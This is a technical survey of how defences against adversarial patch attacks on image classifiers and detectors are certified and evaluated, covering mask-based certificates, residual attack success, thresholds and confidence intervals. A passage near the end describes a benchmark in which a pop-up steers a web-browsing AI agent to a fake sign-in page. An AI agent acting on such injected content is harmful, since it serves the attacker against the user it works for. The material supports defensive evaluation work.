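A certificate is a mathematical proof that no patch within a stated threat model can succeed on a particular image, whatever the attacker knows. A search over patch positions can prove that a system is vulnerable, but finding no successful attack does not prove that the system is safe.

### Bounds from both sides

Chiang and colleagues write the worst-case accuracy described earlier, or robust accuracy, as

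E_(x,y) [ min over p ∈ P, l ∈ L of 1{ F(A(x, p, l)) = y } ]

Here A puts patch p on image x at placement l, and F is the classifier. The part in curly brackets is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E averages the minimums from all the images.

This minimum is too hard to compute exactly for a realistic network. An attack tries only some patches and placements, and the untried ones can only lower the minimum, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because some images without a proof may also be safe. For one CIFAR-10 defence facing a 5 × 5 patch, Chiang and colleagues report 29.1% accuracy under attack and 24.9% certified accuracy. The true value should lie between the two, apart from sampling error due to running the attack on only 400 images.

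A weak attack can give an upper bound that is far too high, as happened when attacks on Local Gradient Smoothing ignored the defence. For the residual detector, the brute-force attack gives an upper bound of about 8% of images, assuming that an alarm counts as a safe outcome and that every undetected patch fooled the classifier. The attack can't rule out a true figure as low as 0%.

### Passing intervals through the network

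Chiang and colleagues begin with one patch position. They replace each pixel in the patch with the interval [0, 1], because the attacker can give it any value in that range, and keep the other pixels at their original values. They then calculate, layer by layer, an interval that contains every value each neuron could take.

For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, let c be the midpoints of the input intervals and r their half-widths. The output intervals have

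midpoint W c + b and half-width |W| r

Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −3 and no added constant. Its first input is a patch pixel, which can take any value in [0, 1], and its second is an ordinary pixel with value 0.4. The output interval has midpoint 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2 and half-width 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the output lies between −1.2 and 0.8. If the next step replaces negative values with zero, the interval becomes [0, 0.8].

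At the last layer, the margin for each wrong class is the lowest possible logit of the true class minus the highest possible logit of the wrong one. For example, if the true class's logit is at least 4 and no other logit can exceed 3, every margin is at least 1, and no patch at this placement can change the label. Chiang and colleagues repeat the calculation at every placement (784 for a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10) and certify the image if the smallest margin overall is positive.

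The intervals are usually wider than they need to be, because the method ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. If two neurons both equal the same patch pixel, which can range from 0 to 1, their difference is always 0, but subtracting their intervals gives a range from −1 to 1. This extra width builds up over the layers, so a network can be safe on an image and still get no certificate.

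Chiang and colleagues therefore train the network to increase its own worst-case margins. This reduces its accuracy on clean images from 66.5% without the defence to 33.9% in the 5 × 5 test. They describe the 24.9% certified accuracy as an average over three networks, but elsewhere report 22.0% for what appears to be the same training, so the higher figure may come from the best of the three.

Training a larger network on every patch placement would have taken almost 15 days, so Chiang and colleagues trained it on a few placements per image. It reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy. Training on fewer placements doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the final check still covers all of them. Even so, they consider the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

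### Covering the patch with masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoid intervals by blanking out the patch. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defence needs a set of masks in which at least one fully covers the patch at any placement. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, they move the mask in steps of s and make it m pixels wide, where

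s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For a 224 × 224 image, a 32 × 32 patch (about 2% of the image) and k = 6, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 × 64. The 36 masks start at rows and columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. For each of the 37,249 possible patch placements, at least one mask covers the whole patch.

The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
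2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority label and add each of the 36 masks on top of it in turn. If all 36 new labels match the minority label, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this check, return the majority label.

The guarantee applies to an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. A tester can check this directly, because 36 masks form only 666 pairs.

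The proof works because a mask that covers the patch makes the attacked image identical to the clean image under the same mask. The attacker therefore can't influence that prediction, which the tester already knows is right. A wrong label can't win unanimously in step 1, because the mask over the patch gives the right label. It can't pass step 2, because one of the added masks covers the patch and breaks the agreement. It can't win by majority in step 3, because the right label would then be a minority label and would already have passed step 2.

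With a vision transformer as its classifier, PatchCleanser labels 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier undefended. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image is 62.1%. On CIFAR-10, with patches of about the same relative size as Chiang and colleagues' 5 × 5 patch, its certified accuracy is 89.1%. Much of the improvement over the interval method comes from the classifier, since PatchCleanser can use any existing network and doesn't need one with narrow intervals.

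The 36-mask version is slow, taking about 0.67 seconds per image. Xiang and colleagues reduced this to 0.08 seconds by using fewer masks, but these masks have to be larger and hide more of the image, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

### Recovering the label or raising an alarm

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery, a guarantee that the system still returns the right label when a patch is present. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines a weaker guarantee, certified detection, as a proof that every patched version of an image that the system mislabels will raise an alarm. If an image has such a proof, a brute-force search over patch placements cannot find a mislabelled version that avoids the alarm.

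One round of masks is enough for detection. The system raises an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image. Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each mask. If a patch then causes the classifier to mislabel the unmasked image, the copy whose mask covers the patch still gets the right label, so the system raises an alarm.

Minority Reports, a defence that uses this idea, reached 74.3% certified accuracy against a 2% patch on ImageNet when Xiang and colleagues ran it with the same masks as PatchCleanser. But it gave up some clean accuracy to reach that higher figure. When both defences had about 84% clean accuracy, each had a certified accuracy of roughly 60%. An attacker can also force Minority Reports to raise an alarm every time, which is a serious problem for a system with no human to take over.

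This kind of detection gives no guarantee if even one mask makes the classifier mislabel the clean image, for example by hiding the object. Zhou and colleagues' detector, HiCert, handles many of these cases by also raising an alarm when a masked copy gets its label with low confidence. If every wrong label among the clean image's masked copies has low confidence, the copy with the patch covered will always set off the alarm, either because its label disagrees or because its confidence is low. The residual detector also checks confidence, but on the image that the attacker controls, whereas HiCert can rely on a copy in which the mask covers the patch.

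On ImageNet with a 2% patch, HiCert reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 percentage points, from 9.1 for the best earlier method. It also raises more alarms, including on clean images, a trade-off that Zhou and colleagues accept. Evaluations of certified detection therefore need to report the false positive rate, as with any other detection method.

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim certified recovery with only one round of masks. They report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. In their main setting, six masks cover the patch wherever it lies. If the labels differ, the system returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does.

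The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote returns the right label. Suppose the six covering masks and a seventh that hides only most of the patch all give the right label, while every other copy gives the same wrong label. The right label then appears seven times, so no label appears exactly six times and the vote returns the wrong one. The 75.5% is close to the 74.3% for Minority Reports, so it may only measure how often the classifier stays correct under a single mask, which is enough for detection but not for recovery. A single round isn't necessarily faster, since the paper's formula gives more than 1,000 masks for this setting, while PatchCleanser usually needs 36 classifications for a clean image.

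### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image and its true label. Certified accuracy therefore estimates what share of images the defence will protect, but it does not show whether the label the defence assigns to any particular incoming image is safe.

A user could run the same check on the incoming image, using the classifier's own label in place of the true one. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the check always fails if the clean image had a certificate and a patch has changed the classifier's label, because the mask over the patch brings back the original label, which disagrees with the new one.

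MRCert uses up to four masks to prove the stronger claim that the system's answer would stay the same if anyone replaced any one patch-sized region of the incoming image. This covers the clean original, because replacing the patch with the original pixels would restore it. The system therefore gives the incoming image the same label it would have given the original, though that label is wrong if the system misclassifies the original.

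The table compares results on ImageNet for a 32 × 32 patch. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser. VOT-CrossCert classifies many small parts of the image and takes a vote. The last column counts images for which the system can certify the clean version and every patched version. PatchCleanser's figures come from a different classifier than the other three.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified with or without a patch |
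|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | not possible |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | not possible |
| VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches of this size. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 24.8% of the images on which the patch had fooled the undefended classifier, and PatchCURE did so for none. But PatchCURE returned the right label on 62.2% of the attacked images, compared with 49.0% for MRCert. PatchCURE would therefore be the better choice unless the user has to know which labels to trust.

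### Images with several labels

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends these guarantees to classifiers that list everything in an image. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether the image contains a bicycle, and runs PatchCleanser on each one. In its certified score, any answer without a PatchCleanser certificate counts as wrong.

On clean MS-COCO images, average precision was 91.1% without a defence and 85.3% with PatchDEMUX. The certified average precision with PatchDEMUX was 44.9%. On PASCAL VOC, the corresponding figures were 96.1%, 92.6% and 56.0%.

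Counting every uncertified answer as wrong can be too pessimistic when the attacker has only one patch. Suppose a patch must be on the left side of the image to hide a dog and on the right side to hide a bicycle. Neither answer is certified, but a single patch cannot remove both. Jacob and colleagues therefore add a version that tracks the vulnerable positions for each class and gives a tighter bound.

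### What the proofs assume about the patch

All these guarantees depend on the permitted size, shape and number of patches. A certificate for a square also covers any smaller shape that fits inside it, but not a long strip with the same number of pixels. Chiang and colleagues calculated separate certificates for other shapes with their larger network. Certified accuracy was 30.3% for 25-pixel squares, 29.0% for 25-pixel lines and 25.1% for the worst rectangles they tried, some of which had slightly more than 25 pixels.

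Xiang and colleagues found that masks for six rectangles are enough to cover any rectangle of up to 1% of an ImageNet image. On 500 images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against any such rectangle, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square. Splitting the attacker's pixels between two patches also made certification harder. Certified accuracy was 63.2% against one 2% square and 45.8% against two 1% squares.

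The defender must choose the maximum patch size beforehand, and the proof doesn't apply to larger patches. Choosing a large size to be safe requires larger masks, and PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% for one covering a quarter of the image. *DorPatch*, by He, Ma and colleagues, defeats PatchCleanser by breaking its assumption that the attacker's pixels all lie in one region that a mask can cover. The resulting mislabelled images can even receive a certificate.

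## Reporting the attack success that remains

Most defences have no certificate, so researchers evaluate them by running attacks and reporting the success rate. How they calculate that rate can change it from under 1% to over 90%, and even two papers with the same threat model can count different things. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed counting an attack on a system with a detector as successful only if it both changes the prediction and evades detection. Earlier work on detectors had measured these separately.

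### Three rates from one experiment

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 patched images. The patch fools the classifier in 500 of them, and 70 of those 500 raise no alarm. This gives three rates:

- Classifier success (s) is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%.
- Evasion (e) is the share of successful patches that raise no alarm, 70 out of 500, or 14%.
- Residual attack success (r) is the share of all attempts that fool the classifier and raise no alarm, 70 out of 1,000, or 7%.

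They are related by

r = s × e

The formula holds only if the tester measures evasion on patches that fool the classifier. Suppose the detector also misses 200 of the 500 harmless patches. It then misses 27% of all patches, and multiplying 50% by 27% gives 13.5%, almost twice the true figure.

Papers use various names for residual attack success. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) calls it the "Undetected Rate". Bryniarski and colleagues call it SR@N, where N is the detector's false positive rate as a percentage. They point out that an SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of attacks reached the target class and none raised an alarm, or that all attacks reached it and 6% raised an alarm. A paper that reports only residual attack success therefore doesn't show whether the classifier or the detector stopped the failed attacks.

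The most important rate depends on the attacker. If an attacker screens patches on the classifier first, each submission succeeds with probability e, which can be much higher than r.

### The residual detector with and without the attacker's knowledge

Arvinte and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner attacks on 256 correctly classified images at 40 placements each, or 10,240 attempts per attack. The table shows their results with κ_det = 3. The residual rates for the unaware attacker are calculated from the other two columns.

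| Patch | Unaware: fools the classifier | Unaware: detector accuracy | Unaware: residual | Full knowledge: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 50.1% | 85.62% | 7.2% | 22.82% |
| Unrestricted | 46.3% | 98.55% | 0.7% | 32.05% |

The calculation assumes that the detector's accuracy is the share of successful patches it caught. Arvinte and colleagues never state this, but two details suggest it. They trained and validated the detector only on successful attacks. They also say that weaker PGD attacks cause fewer missed detections in total because fewer of them fool the classifier, which follows only if they count misses among successful attacks.

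Other readings are possible. If the accuracy covers all attempts, including harmless patches, the residual rate could be up to 14.38% for restricted patches and 1.45% for unrestricted ones. If it covers equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the miss rate and the false positive rate add up to 28.76% in the restricted test and 2.9% in the unrestricted one. If both tests also used the same clean images, the false positive rate is at most 2.9%, so the detector missed at least 25.9% of restricted patches. Their residual rate would be 13% to 14.4%. Under all these readings, the full-knowledge attacker does better than the unaware one.

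The unaware attacker's classifier success is still a useful baseline for measuring how much the detector reduces the success of an attacker who knows everything. Unrestricted patches succeeded 46.3% of the time without the detector and 32.05% with it, a reduction of nearly a third. For restricted patches, the reduction was just over half.

The unaware results also suggest that the unrestricted attack was too weak. An attacker with no restrictions can use any restricted patch, so the best unrestricted attack must fool the classifier at least as often as the best restricted one. Yet the restricted attack succeeded 50.1% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the unrestricted attack. The restricted attack ran for 10,000 iterations in every round of its binary search, while the unrestricted attack apparently ran only once. An unrestricted attacker who used the restricted patches would have a residual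 rate of 7.2%, about ten times the 0.7% in the table.

Arvinte and colleagues give all the counts only for the single-pixel attack. They made 2,700 attempts, trying nine target classes for each of 300 images. Of these attempts, 300 fooled the classifier, and only two of those raised no alarm. Classifier success was therefore 11.1%, evasion 0.67% and residual success 0.07%. The residual network alone caught 60.33% of the successful attacks, which would have left residual success at 4.4%. Adding the confidence check removed nearly all the remaining successes, although an attack that aimed for a lead of 3 might have passed the check more often.

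### Average and worst case over placements

The 32.05% is an average over all attempts. If an image counts as compromised when the attack succeeds at any of its 40 patch placements, the full-knowledge attacker compromised 87.8% of the 256 images with unrestricted patches and 72.65% with restricted ones.

If placements were independent and every image equally vulnerable, almost no image would have resisted. The chance of 40 failures in a row would be

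(1 − 0.3205)^40 ≈ 0.0000002

for unrestricted patches and about 0.00003 for restricted ones. Successes must therefore cluster on certain images.

A simple way to describe this clustering is to give each image its own success rate p, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). The chance that an image resists n placements is then

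(b / (a + b)) × ((b + 1) / (a + b + 1)) × … × ((b + n − 1) / (a + b + n − 1))

For unrestricted patches, a = 0.57 and b = 1.21 reproduce both the 32% average and the 87.8%. With these values, the attacker would compromise 97.5% of images over the 676 placements the paper counts, and 97.6% over the actual 729. The same calculation for restricted patches gives a = 0.33, b = 1.13 and about 89% of images compromised.

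These figures are only an illustration, because an average and a worst case cannot determine the shape of the distribution. For example, suppose 12.2% of images are immune at every placement and the attack has a 36.5% success rate per placement on all the others. The average would still be 32.05% and the worst case 87.8%, but trying more placements would not compromise any more images.

| Placements tried | All images equally vulnerable | Some images immune | Beta distribution |
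|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 10 | 98% | 87% | 74% |
| 40 | 100% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| 729 | 100% | 87.8% | 97.6% |

Arvinte and colleagues could distinguish between these cases without running another attack, just by counting how many images the first ten placements had compromised. A curve of compromised images against the number of placements tried would also let readers judge whether the search was close to finished.

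The paper gives no worst-case figure for the unaware Carlini-Wagner attacker, but the averages limit the possible range. A residual rate of 0.7% is about 69 successful attempts, which could come from as few as two images or as many as 69 (27% of the total). For restricted patches, the roughly 738 successes could come from as few as 19 images or from all 256. So the unaware attacker's restricted patches might have compromised as many images as the full-knowledge attacker's, despite a much lower average.

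### Measuring the range in between

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* defines a rate that covers the range between average and worst case. For each image the classifier gets right without a patch, let u be the share of placements at which the patch fools it. Then

ASR_q = the share of these images for which u > q

An image counts as a successful attack if the patch works at more than a fraction q of the placements. With q = 0, one working placement is enough, which is the worst case. If the share of images that count is plotted against q, the area under the curve from q = 0 to q = 1 equals the average success rate, so one curve gives both the worst-case and average figures that are usually reported.

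At the largest size, PatchMap's Guitar patch has a higher curve than Plate up to about q = 0.4 and a lower one beyond that. Guitar is therefore the better choice for an attacker who can search for a position, and Plate is better for one who cannot control the patch's position.

The formula divides by all 12,544 grid positions, but the largest patch, 50 × 50, fits inside the image at only 7,744 of them. If positions where the patch doesn't fit count as failures, u cannot exceed 62% for the largest patch, compared with 93% for the smallest. Comparisons between sizes should divide by the number of positions where each patch fits.

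A tester can count a placement as a success only if the patch fools the classifier and raises no alarm, which lets ASR_q be used for a system with a detector. For the full-knowledge attack on the residual detector, the beta distribution above would put about 70% of images over q = 0.1 and 27% over q = 0.5. The 27% figure is closer to the risk from a patch that must work from many positions.

*AdvScene* (2026) keeps a patch made for one view unchanged and reports its success separately for groups of camera angles and other viewing conditions, because an average over a whole scene can hide a view from which the attack almost always works.

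### Which images and failures count

Some papers count only images the classifier gets right without a patch, while others count all images. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* reports robust test error, which includes images that were wrong from the start. If A is the accuracy on clean images and s is the attack's success on correctly classified ones, then

robust test error = (1 − A) + A × s

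For the classifier trained on randomly placed patches, three attack runs of 100 steps gave a robust test error of 18.1%. The classifier already misclassified 9.1% of clean images, so the attack succeeded on about 10% of the correctly classified images. A reader who compares the 18.1% with another paper's success rate on correctly classified images will think the attack was nearly twice as effective as it was.

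A patch can also cause an error just by covering something important. To control for this when testing models that locate people, *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) first covers part of each person with a plain grey patch. It then calculates the attack's success only on images where the model still finds the person despite the grey patch. *AdvScene* instead subtracts the failure rate without an adversarial patch from the rate with one.

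If a grey patch causes failures in 30 of 100 images, and an adversarial patch causes failures in those 30 and 42 others, the raw success rate is 72%. Subtracting the grey patch's failure rate gives 42%, and counting only the 70 images in which the grey patch caused no failure gives 60%. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* argues that subtraction understates the adversarial effect when grey patches cause many failures, since fewer images remain in which the adversarial patch can cause a new one. For a defender estimating risk, the relevant figure is 72%, because an attacker gains just as much from an error caused by covering the object as from one caused by the adversarial pattern.

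Covering part of a truck with a grey patch rarely makes the classifier choose one particular wrong class, so errors from the covering alone matter little for the targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on the residual detector. They matter more for the untargeted PGD attacks, where any wrong label counts. A tester could run the grey patch through the whole system and report how often it causes an error without an alarm.

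### False positives and thresholds

A report of the residual success rate should also give the false positive rate at the same threshold. Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the share of attacks detected at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

Fixing the detection rate instead of the false positive rate can be misleading. In the PGD test on the residual detector, with the threshold set to catch 95% of successful attacks, undetected successes made up 0.8% of all attempts for the weakest patches and 4.1% for unrestricted ones. The weakest patches look safest by this measure, but catching 95% of the successful ones meant flagging a quarter of clean images, while catching the same share of unrestricted patches caused almost no false alarms. At a fixed, low false positive rate, the weakest patches would probably have the higher rate of undetected success.

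Readers also have to check which class a paper calls positive. For Carlini and Wagner, a true positive is a detected attack. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) treats correctly classified clean images as the positives, so its "99% true positive rate" means the system accepts 99% of them, which is a false positive rate of 1% in the usual terms for detectors. The paper reports the errors that remain at the threshold that gives this rate instead of ROC-AUC, which it describes as impractical for evaluating detectors because an operator has to choose one threshold.

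The threshold should come from clean images that played no part in building the detector. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, describe a procedure for a detector where high scores indicate an attack. With n clean calibration images and a desired false positive rate α, they sort the scores and use the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold. With 999 images and α = 5%, this is the 950th lowest score. A new clean image from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of scoring higher is at most 5%. If deployed images differ from the calibration images, for example because they come from a darker street, this no longer holds.

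Testing several thresholds can reveal differences between attacks that do not appear at a single threshold. When Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the Honeypot detector at a false positive rate of 5%, their orthogonal and selective methods both succeeded almost every time. At a false positive rate of 50%, the orthogonal method still succeeded 93% of the time, but the selective method succeeded only 50.5% of the time. No operator would accept so many false alarms, but the test shows how far each attack's images were from the detector's usual threshold.

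In a full-knowledge test, the tester has to rerun the attack at each threshold. Arvinte and colleagues designed their full-knowledge patches to pass κ_det = 3. Many of those patches would fail if a tester checked them at κ_det = 8, but an attacker who knew the new threshold would have designed patches to pass it. The paper reports full-knowledge results only for κ_det = 3, so it doesn't show whether raising the threshold would help.

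Some alarms on clean images are also useful, because the classifier's answer was wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore report the share of misclassified clean images that raise no alarm, which they call the false silent ratio. The residual detector flags 17% of clean images at κ_det = 8, and its classifier gets about 10% of clean images wrong. The detector would therefore flag about 8% of correct answers if its alarms included all of those errors, and about 19% if they included none.

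### Steps, restarts and several attacks

An attack's success rate can level off and then rise sharply with more steps, so testers who stop at the plateau, as they often do, can report too low a rate. With three restarts, the robust test error of the classifier trained on randomly placed patches was 16.4% after 10 steps, 16.7% after 25, 16.8% after 50 and 18.1% after 100. A tester could reasonably have stopped at 100 steps, but the error rose to 37.9% at 500 and 57.2% at 1,000. The classifier had trained against 25-step attacks, which may explain why short attacks made so little progress.

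When a tester runs several attacks, the best summary counts an image as compromised if any of them works on it. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but together they compromise every image. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image count partly because it lets testers rank defences. With a separate success rate for each attack, one defence may do better against one attack and another defence against a second, which is especially unhelpful if one of the attacks is weak.

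An attacker who could use either the restricted or the unrestricted full-knowledge attack against the residual detector would compromise at least 87.8% of images. The combined rate would be 100% if the restricted patches worked on all 31 images that resisted the unrestricted ones. Arvinte and colleagues have the data to calculate the exact rate.

Testers need to take more care with repeated attempts when a defence makes random choices. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that a randomised classifier will eventually reject even a clean image if a tester submits it often enough. If each submission has a 2% chance of rejection, the chance of at least one rejection in 50 submissions is 64%. To keep this effect out of its results, the paper uses the same fixed set of random values for each attack.

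Whether a test should allow repeated submissions of the same image depends on the threat model. If a randomised detector misses a certain patch one time in twenty, an attacker who can resubmit the image will soon get through, and the test should include this. If the attacker has only one chance, testing with repeated submissions exaggerates the risk. The residual detector always gives the same answer for the same image, so resubmitting it makes no difference.

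### How much could be chance

In the brute-force test with κ_det = 3, 8% of 200 images resisted, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points on either side would require about 700 images. The full-knowledge results have similar margins, with intervals of 83% to 91% for unrestricted patches and 67% to 78% for restricted ones. Even zero compromised images out of 200 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

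Trying more placements per image doesn't solve this problem. The 32.05% comes from 10,240 attempts, and if these were independent, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. But attempts on the same image tend to succeed or fail together. Under the beta distribution fitted above, they are equivalent to about 680 independent attempts, so the margin is about 3.5 points.

A bootstrap gives a margin without assuming a particular distribution. The tester draws 256 images at random from the original 256, allowing repeats, and recalculates the success rate from all the attempts on those images. The tester does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. PatchMap's evaluation protocol includes 1,000 bootstrap resamples, but its main tables don't show the resulting intervals.

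These margins cover only the choice of images, not the possibility that a better attack exists.

### Distortion

Arvinte and colleagues also report how much the patches change the image. Among attacks made without knowledge of the detector that evaded it, the average distortion was 0.247 for restricted patches and 0.3 for unrestricted ones. For the full-knowledge attacker, it was 0.3 and 0.375, or 21% and 25% higher. They describe the full-knowledge attacker's success as close to 100%, but with more distortion.

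This increase in pixel change is a weak argument for the defence, because an unrestricted attacker may change the pixels by any amount. The averages also cover very different sets of patches. If the residual rates above are right, the 0.3 for unaware unrestricted attacks comes from about 69 patches, and the 0.375 from about 3,280. The 69 patches may have been on images where a small change was enough.

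The scale of the 0.3 figure is also unclear. If it is the usual distortion measure, the square root of the summed squared changes, it implies a typical change of about 0.03 for each of the 108 colour values in a 6 × 6 patch, which is surprisingly faint for an unrestricted patch. It may instead be the typical change per colour value, which would make the patches about ten times stronger. A paper that reports distortion should define its scale and give the distortions for the same images under both attacks.

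### Why finding the patch is not enough

Some papers on patch defences report only how accurately the defence locates the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* argues against this. It measures location accuracy by overlap, which is the number of pixels the defence's mask shares with the true patch, divided by the number of pixels covered by the mask, the patch or both.

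A defence can work even when its mask has a low overlap with the patch. If a mask covers all 100 pixels of a patch and 300 pixels of background, the overlap is 25%, but nothing remains of the patch. A mask that covers 70 of the patch's pixels and no background has an overlap of 70%, but leaves 30 pixels that may still fool the model.

The paper's results show the same pattern. The table compares two defences on three kinds of patch, using average precision (AP) for finding people.

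| Patch | AP without defence | NAPGuard: overlap | NAPGuard: AP | NutNet: overlap | NutNet: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57% | 77.18% | 79.21% | 18.05% | 68.03% |
| TC-EGA | 44.41% | 49.23% | 68.20% | 43.79% | 80.16% |
| DM-NAP | 71.23% | 35.01% | 74.01% | 13.04% | 81.32% |

NAPGuard locates all three patches more accurately, but NutNet protects better against two of them. The column without a defence also matters, because the DM-NAP patch did little damage to begin with. NAPGuard's AP is higher on DM-NAP (74.01%) than on TC-EGA (68.20%), but it improved AP by only about 3 points on DM-NAP, compared with 24 on TC-EGA.

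Defences with similar average results can also differ widely in the worst case. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard all have an average AP between 75.9% and 76.5% against ready-made patches. But NutNet's lowest AP for any combination of patch and object detection model is 55.79%, compared with 46.93% for NAPGuard and 40.99% for PAD.

Detection accuracy has a similar weakness for a defence that raises an alarm. It counts detections of patches that would have done no harm, so it can rise when an attacker switches to patches that are easy to detect but rarely fool the classifier. Residual attack success counts only the patches that fool the classifier without raising an alarm, which are the ones that matter to the user.

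### Attacks that take several steps

When an attack takes time, an alarm may come too late. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests defences for AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf. The attacker shows the agent a pop-up that leads, for example, to a fake sign-in page. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action before the first alarm, since the alarm ends the run.

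The same rule suits a camera. Suppose a person wearing a patch walks past, and the patch fools the classifier in frame 30, but the detector already raised an alarm at frame 10. Frame 30 would count as a success if each frame were scored separately, but the walk as a whole would count as a failure. The rule would also remove most of the brute-force search's advantage, because the first alarm would end the attack.

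A tester should also measure false positives over whole recordings, because a low rate per frame can still produce many false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1% per frame, 39% of innocent people in view for 50 frames would set off the alarm if frames were independent. The real share would be lower because neighbouring frames are similar. Zhang and colleagues count false alarms over whole runs on harmless web pages. DeAction, an existing defence they tested, raised an alarm in 43 of 60 such runs for one type of agent.

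### A model results table

The table below arranges the residual detector's results by what the attacker knows, all with κ_det = 3. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for restricted patches and the second for unrestricted ones. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, except in the top row, where they are the limits implied by the average. The attacker who only suspects a detector needed only to cause any wrong label, while the unaware and full-knowledge attackers had to produce a particular one. The estimate for the attacker with a substitute assumes that a third of attempts beat the substitute and that the 15.22% transfer rate was calculated from those attempts alone.

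| What the attacker knows | Placements per image | Fools the classifier | Of those, no alarm | Residual success per attempt | Images compromised at any placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | 40 | 50.1% / 46.3% | 14.38% / 1.45% | 7.2% / 0.7% | no figure (7–100% / 1–27%) |
| Suspects that a detector exists | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure | 92% (87–95%) |
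| Has trained a substitute | 40 | about 33% (assumed) | 15.22% | about 5% (estimate) | no figure |
| Everything | 40 | no figure | no figure | 22.82% / 32.05% | 72.65% (67–78%) / 87.8% (83–91%) |
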